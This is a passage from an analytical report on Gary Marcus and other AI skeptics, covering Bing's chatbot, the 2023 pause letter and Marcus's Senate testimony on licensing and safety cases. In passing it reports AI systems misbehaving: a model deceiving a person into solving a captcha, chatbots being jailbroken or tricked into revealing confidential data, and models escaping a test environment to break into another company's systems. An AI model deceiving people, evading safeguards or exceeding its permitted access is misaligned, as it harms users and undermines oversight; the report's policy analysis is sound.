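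Marcus offered five possible explanations for what had gone wrong with Bing, though he had no inside knowledge of how Microsoft had built it. One concerned the way OpenAI had made ChatGPT politer, by having people rate its answers and then training it to give the kind they preferred. Bing appeared to run on a newer model, and Marcus suggested that Microsoft had tried to reuse this training and that it hadn't worked. He was applying the old argument about brittleness to the safeguards themselves, and he compared the failure to a network from the AI company DeepMind that set records on Atari games but broke down when somebody moved the paddle a few pixels. If he was right, each new model might need its safety training redone, and nobody could be sure it had worked until the public tried the model.

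There was better evidence for the complaint about Microsoft's conduct. Marcus (2023), in *What did they know, and when did they know it?*, reported that a reader had sent him to a page on Microsoft's website where a user had complained about the chatbot's behaviour in November 2022, more than two months before the launch. Fortune traced similar complaints to users in India. Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature there since late 2020, using earlier models, and that what it learned had helped it prepare the new Bing.

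In June, Business Today (2023) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing the chatbot into Bing. A later *New Yorker* investigation, summarised by Madhyamam, found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, on users in India without clearance from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in those tests but confirmed it after the investigation appeared. Marcus knew none of this in February, but it strengthens his case because Microsoft had reason to expect trouble from Bing, whereas Tay had surprised its makers.

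He and Rempel Garner asked governments to pause the release of chatbots to hundreds of millions of people until there was a system for checking their safety, while letting research continue. The harms they listed so far were real but far smaller than the dangers their essay raised. A science-fiction publisher had stopped accepting stories because it was receiving so many machine-written ones, several banks had forbidden their staff to use ChatGPT, and Replika, a company that sells chatbot companions, had changed its policies in a way that left some users distraught.

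In *The long shadow of GPT*, Marcus said the only honest answer to whether language models would do more good than harm was that "we don’t yet know". He was most afraid of harms nobody had thought of. In one of the new examples he had just received, someone had asked a professor for comments on a paper the professor had never written, apparently because a chatbot had invented it.

### Power instead of intelligence

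By late March, people were asking whether Marcus had changed his mind about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had told CBS that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity, and Marcus had passed on Hinton's concerns on Twitter with a thought experiment about a 1% risk. Marcus had also signed the pause letter, which he said he had not helped draft. On the day the letter became public, he explained his position in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can.

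Marcus began his essay by saying that his beliefs had not changed. He still thought language models had little to do with AGI, and he agreed with LeCun that they were an "off-ramp" from the road to it. He didn't expect machines to improve themselves rapidly any time soon, which he thought was what Hinton and Musk feared. His earlier record supports his claim that these views were not new.

Marcus's central claim was that a machine need not be superintelligent to do serious harm. People of ordinary intelligence have caused all kinds of trouble throughout history, he wrote, and what matters most is often "not intelligence but power", which usually depends on what someone has access to. A single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. This imagined case shows, without needing data, that low intelligence doesn't make a system safe. The low-risk inference considers whether a machine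 could take control from people who resist it, but leaves out the possibility that someone could give it control.

However, Marcus made power and intelligence sound more separate than they are, because intelligence is one way to get power. A clever swindler without a password can talk somebody into giving it to him. People who fear a takeover worry about access that a machine acquires for itself, and how much it could acquire depends a good deal on how intelligent it is. The example of the idiot with the codes covers only the access that people hand over.

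Marcus then applied the point to the AI of 2023. He coined the term "Mediocre AI" for systems that are unreliable but widely deployed. He measured deployment by both how many people use a system and how much it can do in the world. As an example of the latter, he cited Adept, a start-up that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate "any software tool or API in the world". An API is a connection through which one program gives instructions to another. An unreliable chatbot can waste a user's time by inventing a flight, but if it also has the user's credit card, it might buy a ticket to the wrong city.

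The funding is good evidence that investors wanted language models to have this kind of access, but it doesn't show that Adept's product worked or had hurt anyone. Marcus had firmer evidence about the number of users, because ChatGPT's popularity was widely known by then.

One of Marcus's two pieces of evidence for his argument about criminals was OpenAI's observation that a language model had tricked a person into solving a captcha for it, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. Marcus inferred that in the hands of a criminal such a model could "create all kinds of mayhem". A single case shows that the trick is possible, but not how often it would work. The example also fits poorly with his central claim, because the model succeeded by being clever enough to deceive someone.

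The other piece of evidence was a report that Europol, the European Union's police agency, had published the day before. Europol expected language models to help criminals write fraudulent e-mails faster, more convincingly and in greater numbers, and to imitate the way a particular person writes. Europol knows crime well, and the mechanism is obvious, since a fraudster no longer needs to write good French to send a convincing e-mail in it. But the report listed possibilities without counting how many such crimes had happened.

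Marcus's most extreme warning was that terrorists using language models, perhaps combined with mass propaganda, might bring about a nuclear war or deliberately release a disease worse than COVID-19. This is conjecture. The Europol passage he quoted on terrorism was about finding information on matters such as financing and anonymous file sharing, and he didn't explain how that could lead to a nuclear war. He said that "we have no earthly idea" how likely any of it was, and that the 1% in his tweet was only a thought experiment. He firmly claimed only that the probability wasn't zero, which is also true of many dangers that nobody should spend much time on.

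Marcus ended by arguing that people had few means of controlling the AI they already had and that a future, more capable kind might be harder to control, so they should treat language models as a "dress rehearsal". Even someone who doubts the talk of nuclear war can accept this argument. If Microsoft could not stop a search engine from declaring its love to a journalist, there is reason to doubt that companies would do better with something stronger. The argument also brought Marcus closer to the people who feared superintelligence than he had been in 2019, when he complained that unlikely stories about robots got too much attention. He now wrote that criticising others for worrying about the wrong risks "isn't helping anybody".

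### What had changed

Much of this predated ChatGPT. In 2014, Marcus linked danger to the power of automated systems, and in 2019 he and Davis described how easily people overestimate a machine. In *Oops! How Google bombed, while doing pretty much exactly the same thing*, Marcus (2023) traced his first warning about hallucination to 2001.

Chatbots had far more users than the systems that worried Marcus and Davis in 2019, which mostly affected people who had bought a Tesla or been arrested. By early 2023, anyone with a web browser could ask a chatbot for advice about breast milk, so even a low rate of bad advice would reach a great many people.

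Connecting one model to many other programs was also new, but in March 2023 it was still mostly a plan. Adept wanted to connect a single unreliable model to all other software. The trading program in Marcus's 2014 warning had access to other software too, but it did only one job, and its makers had chosen the connection.

For Marcus, the biggest influence seems to have been how companies behaved. In December he was already alarmed about misinformation, but he mostly proposed that websites and lawmakers deal with the results. After Bing's chatbot misbehaved, he wanted governments to control releases, though the model had not become much worse since December. He had learned that a large company would keep a misbehaving chatbot in service, which his explanation for Alexa had given him little reason to expect.

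He had also become more concerned about misuse. His earlier warnings were mostly about accidents, such as a robot dropping your grandfather or a car hitting a fire engine. After ChatGPT, he put propaganda and cybercrime near the top of his concerns. In an April 2023 essay about a Belgian man who killed himself after weeks of talking to a chatbot, he said he expected misinformation, cybercrime and lost jobs to do more harm to society than bad medical and psychiatric advice. Brittleness explains the bad advice much better than it explains the other three harms, which matters when judging his shift.

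### The others

The pattern is weak among critics other than Marcus, though Etzioni looks like the best second case. He had spent nearly thirty years as one of the most optimistic researchers in AI, but by the middle of 2023 he was distressed that deepfakes, realistic fake recordings or images made with AI, would swing a major election, according to The New York Times' *An A.I. Researcher Takes On Election Deepfakes*. In January 2024 he founded TrueMedia.org, a non-profit that offered tools for detecting them. Garrett Camp, a co-founder of Uber, funded it through his foundation. *Announcing TrueMedia.org* (2024) explained that the work was urgent because the cost of forging video, audio and images had plunged. GeekWire reported that the group predicted "a tsunami of disinformation" in that year's elections.

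Etzioni was among the first researchers to warn that AI would speed up disinformation, and he did so in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. After its release, he considered the problem more urgent and spent more of his time on it. His worry also had little to do with the flaws that the skeptics saw in neural networks. A deepfake of a candidate is dangerous because the network that made it is good at imitating faces and voices.

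Brittleness is relevant to Etzioni's work in another way, because TrueMedia.org used AI to find the fakes. A detector trained on last year's forgeries may miss those made by a new program. Etzioni later handed the project to Georgetown University, where researchers would continue developing the detector, according to the McCourt School of Public Policy's *TrueMedia finds new home at Georgetown’s McCourt School*.

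Davis joined Marcus in the warnings of 2019 but did not co-write the essays that mark Marcus's turn. Marcus mentions him in one of them when repeating their book's advice on what journalists should ask when a company announces a breakthrough, and says that every word still applies. This is a sign of continuity in Marcus's thinking, but it does not show whether ChatGPT made Davis more worried. Mitchell had already warned about misplaced trust in 2018, before ChatGPT was released.

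LeCun and Marcus both thought language models were a dead end, but they disagreed about whether it was safe to give one to the public. LeCun worked at Meta, which released Galactica. When Marcus attacked Galactica for inventing science, he noted that LeCun was "really, really proud of it".

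## Why did some skeptics sign the 2023 pause letter while others refused?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of their strongest models for six months. Marcus and Booch signed it, and Davis apparently did too. Other critics of language models condemned the letter, although they shared many of Marcus's fears.

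### One request and four questions

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a public, verifiable pause that included every major developer, and for governments to impose one if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The rules would have to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter is dated 22 March, but the public first saw it on 28 March, after an embargoed copy had leaked on social media.

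The institute justified the request by asking whether to let machines fill our information channels with propaganda, to automate away all the jobs, to develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and to risk losing control of our civilisation. Propaganda requires only fluent, cheap AI, while losing control of civilisation would take far more capable AI. The footnotes are similarly mixed, listing Bostrom's *Superintelligence* alongside *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by critics who thought language models stitched words together without understanding their meaning.

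Someone worried by only one of the letter's four questions could still support its call for a pause. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) encouraged this. It told people who thought AGI was hype "that's OK", because criminals could misuse existing systems and those systems could mislead ordinary users. Only the institute's staff and a few advisers, including Stuart Russell, had worked on the text. The other signers first saw it when they were asked to sign.

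However, a pause in training would have addressed some fears better than others. It might have delayed a dangerous future model, but it would have left ChatGPT and Bing running. Someone worried about chatbots already giving bad medical advice would have found more relevant requests later in the letter. The signers asked for research to make existing systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal". They also asked for watermarks on machine-made media, outside audits, a dedicated regulator and legal liability for harm.

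By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures. The signers included Steve Omohundro, whose chess-playing robot Marcus had written about in 2013, and Nate Soares, who ran MIRI.

### Why Marcus signed

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for work on deep learning, had debated the method with Marcus in 2019. Both signed the 2023 letter, but for nearly opposite reasons. Bengio wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he was responding to an "unexpected acceleration" in the technology and probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier.

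Marcus wrote that his own fears had "less to do with recent advances in technology per se" than with what he had recently seen people do. He had thought Microsoft was becoming more responsible, but in February its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Marcus rated his worry at 9 on a scale from 1 to 10, up from 6 a year earlier.

He was most immediately worried about the 2024 American election, which he expected to be a "train wreck". In Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says* (2023), he said that anyone could now publish fake news stories that looked like they came from real publications, in so many versions that readers would believe nothing. When the interviewer suggested that he worried more about malicious people than malicious machines, he said that was "100% true". But he repeated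 his objection to connecting unreliable chatbots to everything else.

Marcus signed because he thought "it was time for people to speak up in a coordinated way", though he did not expect the labs to stop. By the time he saw the letter, its text was final and about thirty prominent people had signed it. He would have preferred the halt to deployment that he and Rempel Garner had proposed a month earlier. Companies would then have released their systems in phases, as drug companies do with medicines, and made a case for the safety of each. He decided that criticising the letter or promoting his own plan would do less good than joining a coalition that included people he often disagreed with, such as Bengio and Musk.

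He had two reservations about the letter, and said he held his nose about both. The letter made AGI sound much closer than he believed it was. It also set the limit at GPT-4 when nobody outside OpenAI knew how large GPT-4 was. The institute responded to the second problem by saying that regulators could measure a model's power by the amount of computation used to train it. That is workable in principle, but OpenAI would still have had to disclose the figure for GPT-4.

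Marcus's argument about mediocre AI supports the plan to halt deployment much better than it supports a halt to training, which would have limited the use of such systems only by keeping the next model out of products for a while. His signature is therefore better evidence of his political strategy than of what he thought would make people safer.

The strategy's drawback was that Marcus was lending his name to a forecast he didn't believe. Just before the letter's release, a colleague had asked him whether it would "create unjustified fears of imminent AGI". Marcus replied to such complaints that "there’s enough risk to go around". That is a good reason for different people to work on different dangers, but it doesn't address whether the letter would mislead the public about one of them.

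### Booch, Davis and the missing names

The institute lists Booch among the letter's prominent signers. In 2016 he had called worry about superintelligence a dangerous distraction, yet in 2023 he signed a letter that included a question about minds that might replace us. Marcus, who said he and Booch agreed about 97% of the time, described him as a software architect who had been speaking out about how unreliable current AI techniques were for building software. If that was why Booch signed, he may not have changed his mind about superintelligence, but this is Marcus's description and not Booch's own explanation.

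The evidence that Davis signed is thinner. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was spending a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety, named him among the signers in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*. But Aaronson wrote in the first days after the letter's release, when the institute was still removing false names that somebody had added maliciously, and Davis does not appear on the list of prominent signers from May. Still, signing would have fit his earlier views, since he had been open to limits on AI research in 2014.

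Melanie Mitchell, Etzioni and LeCun are not on the May list either. The list contains only about 110 of the 27,565 names, so a missing name does not show that the person refused to sign. Melanie Mitchell is also a different person from Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, who was among the letter's best-known opponents.

### What the early signers told two students

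In *The Open Letter Controversy*, Marcus said that many signers worried "at least as much about short-term risk" as about the distant future. Two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), tested this in *Why They're Worried* by asking signers themselves. They e-mailed the first hundred signers whose addresses were public and nearly every other early signer connected with MIT. They sent 143 e-mails and received 37 contributions (about 26%). They interviewed 21 people and offered questionnaires to those who had no time for an interview. The participants lived on five continents and ranged from retired academics to chief executives.

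Struckman and Kupiec reported that a large majority of participants did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario that some parts of the document warn about", as one anonymous participant put it. They gave no percentage, and their questionnaires asked people to rate statements about the letter, a moratorium and AGI but didn't mention extinction. The "large majority" is therefore the students' own reading of what people said and wrote.

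Few of the signatories expected a pause. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, pointed out that the companies were unlikely to stop because none of them trusted the others to do the same. Some signatories disliked the letter itself. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a researcher at Northeastern University, thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but saw that the famous names would attract attention. Others wanted to alert regulators or give companies an excuse to be careful.

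They were afraid mostly because nobody could explain how the models reached their answers. Andrew Barto, who helped create reinforcement learning (training a program through rewards), compared AI developers unfavourably with civil engineers, who wouldn't test a new kind of bridge by letting the public drive over it. Marcus and Davis had made much the same complaint in 2019, comparing AI with lifts.

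The interviewees' other concerns varied widely. Several feared propaganda and convincing falsehoods, or people becoming emotionally attached to chatbots. Vardi expected better phishing e-mails, and Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in Johannesburg, expected criminals to imitate people's voices in false kidnapping claims. Phillip Isola of MIT worried most about weapons. Most interviewees mentioned lost jobs, and some objected to the power of a few companies or to the treatment of the badly paid workers who label training data. Very few mentioned AI's energy use.

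A few did fear extinction. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, thought it unsafe to develop anything stronger than GPT-4, and said that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to. But participants' fears of catastrophe and everyday harm overlapped. Rosman talked mostly about fraud and unemployment, but he also feared that people would use AI to make poisons that could kill large numbers.

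The study's 37 contributions show convincingly that people could sign without fearing extinction, but not how many signers had no such fear. People with reservations may have been more eager than others to explain themselves, and at least one contributor, a retired Microsoft vice-president, had not signed. According to MIT News, WIRED's report on the study concluded that "relatively few" signers saw AI as a looming threat to humanity, which is more than the data can show. None of the skeptics discussed here is among the participants the students thanked by name.

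### The Stochastic Parrots statement

Some of the angriest criticism came from researchers whose work the institute had cited. The linguist Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major, Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, who runs the research institute DAIR, had worked on *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them.

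They listed three harms that were already happening: companies were exploiting workers and taking people's data, machine-made media was spreading fast, and power was becoming concentrated among a few people. They blamed the neglect of these harms on longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is among our most important moral tasks. They wanted laws that would require companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and hold them accountable for their products' output. They also wanted the people most affected by AI, such as artists and gig workers, to have a say.

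They were right that the letter didn't mention exploited workers or stolen data, but they went too far when they wrote that it addressed none of the ongoing harms. It called for liability and for watermarks, which they had just praised and which are meant to deal with machine-made media.

Their argument about hype is harder to answer. They wrote that talking about "powerful digital minds", as the letter did, encourages users to trust ChatGPT uncritically and to blame the machine for what its makers did. This should worry Marcus, because it is the gullibility gap that he and Davis described in 2019. A widely read letter that exaggerates what AI can do may increase the danger that led him to sign it.

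Marcus agreed that the letter was "hypey" but didn't think this weakened the case for reining in systems that companies were releasing so widely. He called the conclusion of Gebru and her colleagues' statement reasonable, but objected that they had made exploitative practices "the focus" instead of "a focus", leaving out mass misinformation and cybercrime. Since they had criticised language models for years, he argued, they could hardly want OpenAI to build GPT-5, and they had missed a chance to oppose it. Cancer researchers and road-safety researchers, he said by comparison, don't belittle each other's work. The letter's organisers replied that they too cared about present harms and had supported laws against them, including the EU's AI Act.

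The comparison with cancer works only if attention to one danger doesn't reduce attention to another. Gebru and her colleagues thought it did, though they offered no measurements. Bender told Marketplace that the letter was full of "unhinged AI hype" and that people should focus on risks that were already apparent. The programme pointed out that Marcus had given many of the same risks as his reasons for signing. Bender and Marcus largely agreed about what was wrong with chatbots, but disagreed about whether it was worth allying with people who feared superintelligence.

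Margaret Mitchell made the more practical complaint that it was unclear what would count as more powerful than GPT-4, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Marcus had raised the same problem on the day of the release but still signed the letter.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's objection

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that each of the letter's questions raised a speculative danger in place of a real one. Their AI Snake Oil post *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* starts with propaganda. They said that propaganda is easy to write but hard to get people to see, and that they had found no prominent case of anyone using freely available language models to spread disinformation. They were more worried about people relying on the models' mistakes. The technology site CNET, for example,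 had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41 of them.

They doubted that AI would replace all jobs, but saw companies using artists' work without payment and paying workers less than two dollars an hour to filter toxic text for ChatGPT. They worried about security rather than a loss of control over civilisation. Users had already tricked almost every chatbot into revealing confidential details. An attacker might do the same to an AI assistant with access to someone's e-mail, without needing a more capable model.

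Their objection applies only partly to Marcus. The CNET articles are a good example of what he meant by unreliable AI, and his complaint about connecting chatbots to everything resembles their point about security. But he put the danger of propaganda first, and they called it speculative.

Kapoor and Narayanan also thought a pause would fail. They wrote that language models were far cheaper to build than nuclear weapons, and that people could already run one about as capable as GPT-3 on a 2020 MacBook Air. They expected new abilities and risks to come mostly from developers building existing models into thousands of programs. They proposed treating AI as a matter of product safety and consumer protection, with different rules for a search engine and a medical application.

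The laptop example shows that nobody can recall a model once it is on people's computers. It doesn't show that governments couldn't stop the few companies able to train something stronger than GPT-4, which were the companies the organisers wanted to pause. Kapoor and Narayanan argued more convincingly that a pause on new models would do nothing about the ones already in use. Marcus's plan to halt deployment would have addressed more of this objection, and he based it on the testing of medicines, which is itself a form of product safety. He complained that most of the letter's critics had offered no alternative, but Kapoor and Narayanan had offered one.

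### Aaronson's challenge

Aaronson did not think it absurd to treat AI with extreme caution, and said that one major human tragedy caused by a generative model might persuade him to support a pause. But he was baffled by signers who had been calling GPT unimpressive until about a week earlier. If GPT-4 is dangerous because it is too stupid, he asked, wouldn't a smarter GPT-5 be safer, and shouldn't the labs hurry to build it?

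Marcus repeated that his views hadn't changed and that wide deployment made unreliable systems dangerous. Aaronson's conclusion follows only if people would use GPT-5 just as they used GPT-4. If the new model made errors half as often but people relied on it for ten times as many decisions, the number of harmful mistakes could go up.

Aaronson also passed on the reasoning of a friend, an academic who had long been skeptical of AI doom but had signed. Researchers had written papers about the safety problems of ChatGPT, and OpenAI made them obsolete a few months later by releasing GPT-4. The friend did not want that to happen again with GPT-5. Aaronson joked that six months was just long enough to get papers into conferences, but his friend's point was serious. If companies replace their models faster than outsiders can examine them, the public will always be using systems with undiscovered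 faults. This is one of the few reasons for signing that supports a pause in training and doesn't depend on AI being close to superintelligence.

Padhraic Smyth, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, signed the letter because researchers lack the tools to determine what a trained model can do, according to Murray. His colleague Sameer Singh did not sign. He was also concerned, but mainly that models were less reliable than they seemed.

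### After the letter

The labs kept training, and six months later Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, told The Guardian (2023) that the companies were locked in a "race to the bottom". He too said he had not expected the letter to stop them.

In July 2026, employees of the leading labs published their own letter, which asked for less than the 2023 letter had. They wanted the US government to help develop methods that countries could later use to slow AI development. According to Fortune (2026), experts said that no company could credibly slow down alone, as Kuipers had argued in 2023. The new letter also avoided spelling out the worst dangers. Zvi observed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this let people sign "without having to endorse a particular view of the risks we face". Marcus and Vardi had no such option in 2023 and signed a letter that they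 partly disbelieved.

Refusing to sign in 2023 didn't reveal someone's views any more clearly than signing did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, was more frightened of AI than almost anyone who signed. Zvi reported in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* that Yudkowsky welcomed the letter as a step in the right direction but would not sign it because he considered a six-month pause far too short. Booch's signature alone is therefore poor evidence that he had come to fear the superintelligence he dismissed in 2016.

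## What did Marcus tell the Senate, and what rules did the skeptics want?

On 16 May 2023, seven weeks after the pause letter came out, Marcus testified before the US Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The other witnesses were Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, opened it by playing a statement that ChatGPT had written and a voice-cloning program had produced in an imitation of his voice.

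The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that all three witnesses wanted some regulation. Senator Richard Durbin said he couldn't remember large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation. The witnesses disagreed about what the rules should cover.

### The case Marcus made

Marcus first warned about propaganda. He said that AI would create "persuasive lies at a scale humanity has never seen before", which outsiders would use to affect elections and insiders would use to manipulate markets. He gave no example of either. He also feared that chatbots could shape users' opinions without the users noticing, which would give great power to whoever chose the training data. He cited a study, not yet peer reviewed, which found that interacting with an opinionated language model changed people's views. Since OpenAI had not disclosed what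 it trained GPT-4 on, people outside the company could not easily tell which way the model might sway its users.

His examples of unreliability were more concrete. One chatbot had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a *Washington Post* article that didn't exist. Another seemed to have played a part in a person's suicide, apparently the Belgian case Marcus had written about in April, and had never directed the person to human help. A third, available to millions of children, had told a tester posing as a 13-year-old how to lie to her parents about going away with a 31-year-old man.

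Altman said that users were fairly sophisticated and understood that they had to check what the models told them. This is a poor answer to Marcus's examples, because the professor could be harmed by a conversation between a chatbot and a stranger, and a child or a suicidal person is badly placed to check anything. Altman also admitted he worried that people would use their own judgment less as the models improved, so better models alone would not remove the danger.

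Marcus blamed a "perfect storm" of irresponsible companies, widespread deployment, weak regulation and unreliable technology. Only the last is a fault in the AI itself, and he didn't expect anyone to fix it soon. Most of the rules he proposed would therefore control how companies release AI and what they disclose about it.

Marcus said little about AI takeover. He told the senators that AGI was not close and might take 50 years, and that long-term risk was not "where we are right now", though people would have to plan for it as machines gained more influence over the world. But he did press Altman on the subject. Blumenthal had quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that he might have had jobs in mind, and Altman had answered by talking about jobs. Marcus then remarked that Altman had never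 said what his worst fear was. Altman replied that the industry might cause "significant harm to the world", but did not mention extinction.

### Who would need permission

Senator Lindsey Graham asked each witness whether the United States needed a new agency to license AI. Altman said yes and Marcus said "absolutely". Montgomery preferred to build on existing regulators, though she said some systems might need a licence. She later told Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine the need for a specialised agency.

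Altman and Marcus would have licensed different things, though they sounded as if they agreed. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Altman proposed a licence for models above a certain level of capability. He said the easiest way to set the level was by the amount of computation used in training, but he preferred to go by what a model could do, such as helping someone create a new biological agent. He also wanted to test whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked how such a scheme would work, he said it was meant for the approach to AGI, not for what models could do at the time.

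Marcus wanted companies to need permission before releasing a system to a large number of people. He told Senator John Kennedy that before a company gave a product to 100 million users, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it." Montgomery wanted the rules to depend on how a system was used, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, such as elections. Hirono doubted that this would work for a chatbot, since the same program can write a joke or help with election fraud.

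A mediocre chatbot with 200 million users would have needed a review under Marcus's rule but perhaps no licence under Altman's. Altman's scheme would have suited OpenAI in one way, because it left ChatGPT largely alone. But he also said regulatory pressure should fall most heavily on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, which would probably be the first to need licences.

They also differed over who should check AI systems. Altman asked for audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. Marcus wanted independent scientists to examine systems before their release. Montgomery wanted companies to assess the effects of high-risk systems themselves and attest that they had done so. Her plan would have been the easiest to start, but it relied most on the companies' honesty, which Marcus doubted.

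### How the rules would work

Marcus's main proposal was a safety case, a documented argument by a company that its product is safe enough to release. He took the idea from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires evidence from clinical trials before a drug goes on sale. The proposal also resembles the engineering standards he and Davis had asked for in 2019. Marcus added some details in *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023), his answers to questions the senators sent him after the hearing.

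Suppose a company wants to offer a chatbot that answers medical questions. For a small research trial, it would need to do little more than register. Before offering the chatbot to 100 million people, it would have to submit a safety case to the agency explaining why the benefits outweigh the risks. Outside experts would examine the evidence and try the system themselves. They could ask for more data or further safeguards, and the company could not proceed until they were satisfied. The agency would keep watching after the release and could order the company to withdraw the chatbot. At the hearing, Marcus said that a company might first release a system to one million or ten million people, to find problems before they affected everyone.

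The outside scientists would need to know what data the model was trained on. If that data included the medical exam used to test the model, a high score might show only that the model had memorised the answers. Marcus therefore wanted companies to disclose their training data, at least to inspectors. He supported Blumenthal's idea of "nutrition labels" listing a model's ingredients and accuracy, but warned that they would mean little without this disclosure.

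Marcus thought the national agency should have Cabinet rank, because there were many risks and no existing body had enough expertise to follow them all. It would coordinate regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission and look for gaps between their powers. It would also enforce audits for problems such as bias and medical misinformation. In his written answers, he also proposed licences and watermarks that would let people trace harmful output to the program that produced it. Companies could then be liable even for indirect harm, such as when someone used their tools to mass-produce misinformation.

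Marcus had proposed an international agency in *The Economist* in April 2023, in an essay with the AI researcher Anka Reuel. He told the Senate that an agency would also benefit companies, since they wouldn't want to train a separate model for each of 190 countries. That exaggerates the problem, because a company can often adapt one model to local rules without training it again from scratch. He also suggested an AI safety version of CERN, the European physics laboratory. CERN does research and has no power to inspect anyone, so it matches only part of what he wanted. Altman pointed instead to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which does carry out inspections. He thought America's influence over the supply of advanced chips could help it set international standards. When asked how a world body would get its authority, Marcus said that was over his pay grade.

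Finally, he wanted public money for AI that could reason about human values. He thought current language models were a poor basis for such AI, so the proposal also favoured his side of a scientific dispute.

His plan for copyright would have gone further by requiring companies to get an artist's permission to train on copyrighted work. After perhaps three years, companies would lose legal access to such work altogether for any system that didn't let them identify and pay the sources of its output. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, Marcus explained that generative AI can't trace its sources because it breaks its training material into small pieces and keeps no record of where they came from. Unless someone solved that problem, his deadline would have forced companies to change their technology or train it on much less material.

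### Which dangers the rules would catch

The safety case works well for unreliable products, because a chatbot with few users can do only limited damage while scientists look for its faults. It works less well for takeover risk, because a dangerous model might do harm before its developer releases it. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of some of its models, the models got out of the test environment and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. This was far from a takeover, but a rule that applies only at wide release would not have covered it. Altman's proposed tests for copying and escape were aimed at this sort of event, although they too would need to be done early enough.

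Recall powers have a similar limit, since they work only on models that run on a company's own servers. Marcus told Hirono that he was frightened by Auto-GPT, a free program that let a language model use the internet and write software by itself. He wanted an outside agency to be satisfied about the cybersecurity risks before anyone released such a product. But Auto-GPT was open-source, and somebody had built it within weeks of OpenAI releasing the tools behind it. Building it would not have required a big company or a hundred million users.

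Liability and watermarks help mainly with errors and fraud, since suing after a true catastrophe would be little use. Independent scientists and an agency could help with either kind of danger, depending on what they test for. Research into AI that understands human values would matter at least as much for a superintelligent machine as for a chatbot. Marcus also told Blumenthal that regulators should watch what AI can do on the internet, such as ordering equipment or chemicals. That worry applies whether the AI is careless or hostile, and it follows from his view that power matters more than intelligence.

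### Incumbents, delays and missing tests

Altman and Marcus both raised the objection at the hearing that licensing would protect the largest companies, which could afford the lawyers and paperwork. Marcus warned of a regime that only appears to do something while it "keep[s] out the little players". He proposed requiring almost nothing for small releases. This would protect a laboratory or a new company only until its product became popular. A small firm whose product spread as fast as ChatGPT might suddenly have to stop growing while it prepared a safety case.

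Senator Josh Hawley objected that agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they regulate, and suggested letting injured people sue instead. Marcus didn't want to rule out lawsuits but said they could take a decade or more. He also thought they would be a poor remedy for harms spread over millions of people, such as a flood of misinformation. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, worried less about industry control of an agency than about whether it would have enough money and scientists. He told the witnesses that he could create ten agencies, but without those resources "you guys will run circles around them."

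A review could also delay useful products. Drug trials often take years, while AI companies may replace a model within months. Altman argued that early release was a safety measure because it let society learn about AI while the systems were still weak. He thought it would be much worse to build something very powerful in secret and then release it all at once. That is a good reason to let people try AI, but the learning doesn't require 100 million users. Marcus's gradual release would preserve most of it and reduce the damage from a mistake.

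The lack of an agreed test for safety is harder to overcome. A drug trial measures whether patients with a particular illness get better and what side effects they suffer, but people use chatbots for almost anything. Marcus himself told Hirono that nobody knew how to build a system that understood harm in all its forms. He proposed, in effect, that the company be required to argue its case and that qualified reviewers judge it, as in scientific peer review. But the reviewers would still need to decide how much risk to accept. Marcus later observed that people can jailbreak essentially every language model, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards, so reviewers who insisted on a model that nobody could jailbreak would approve few, if any.

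### From Congress to the states

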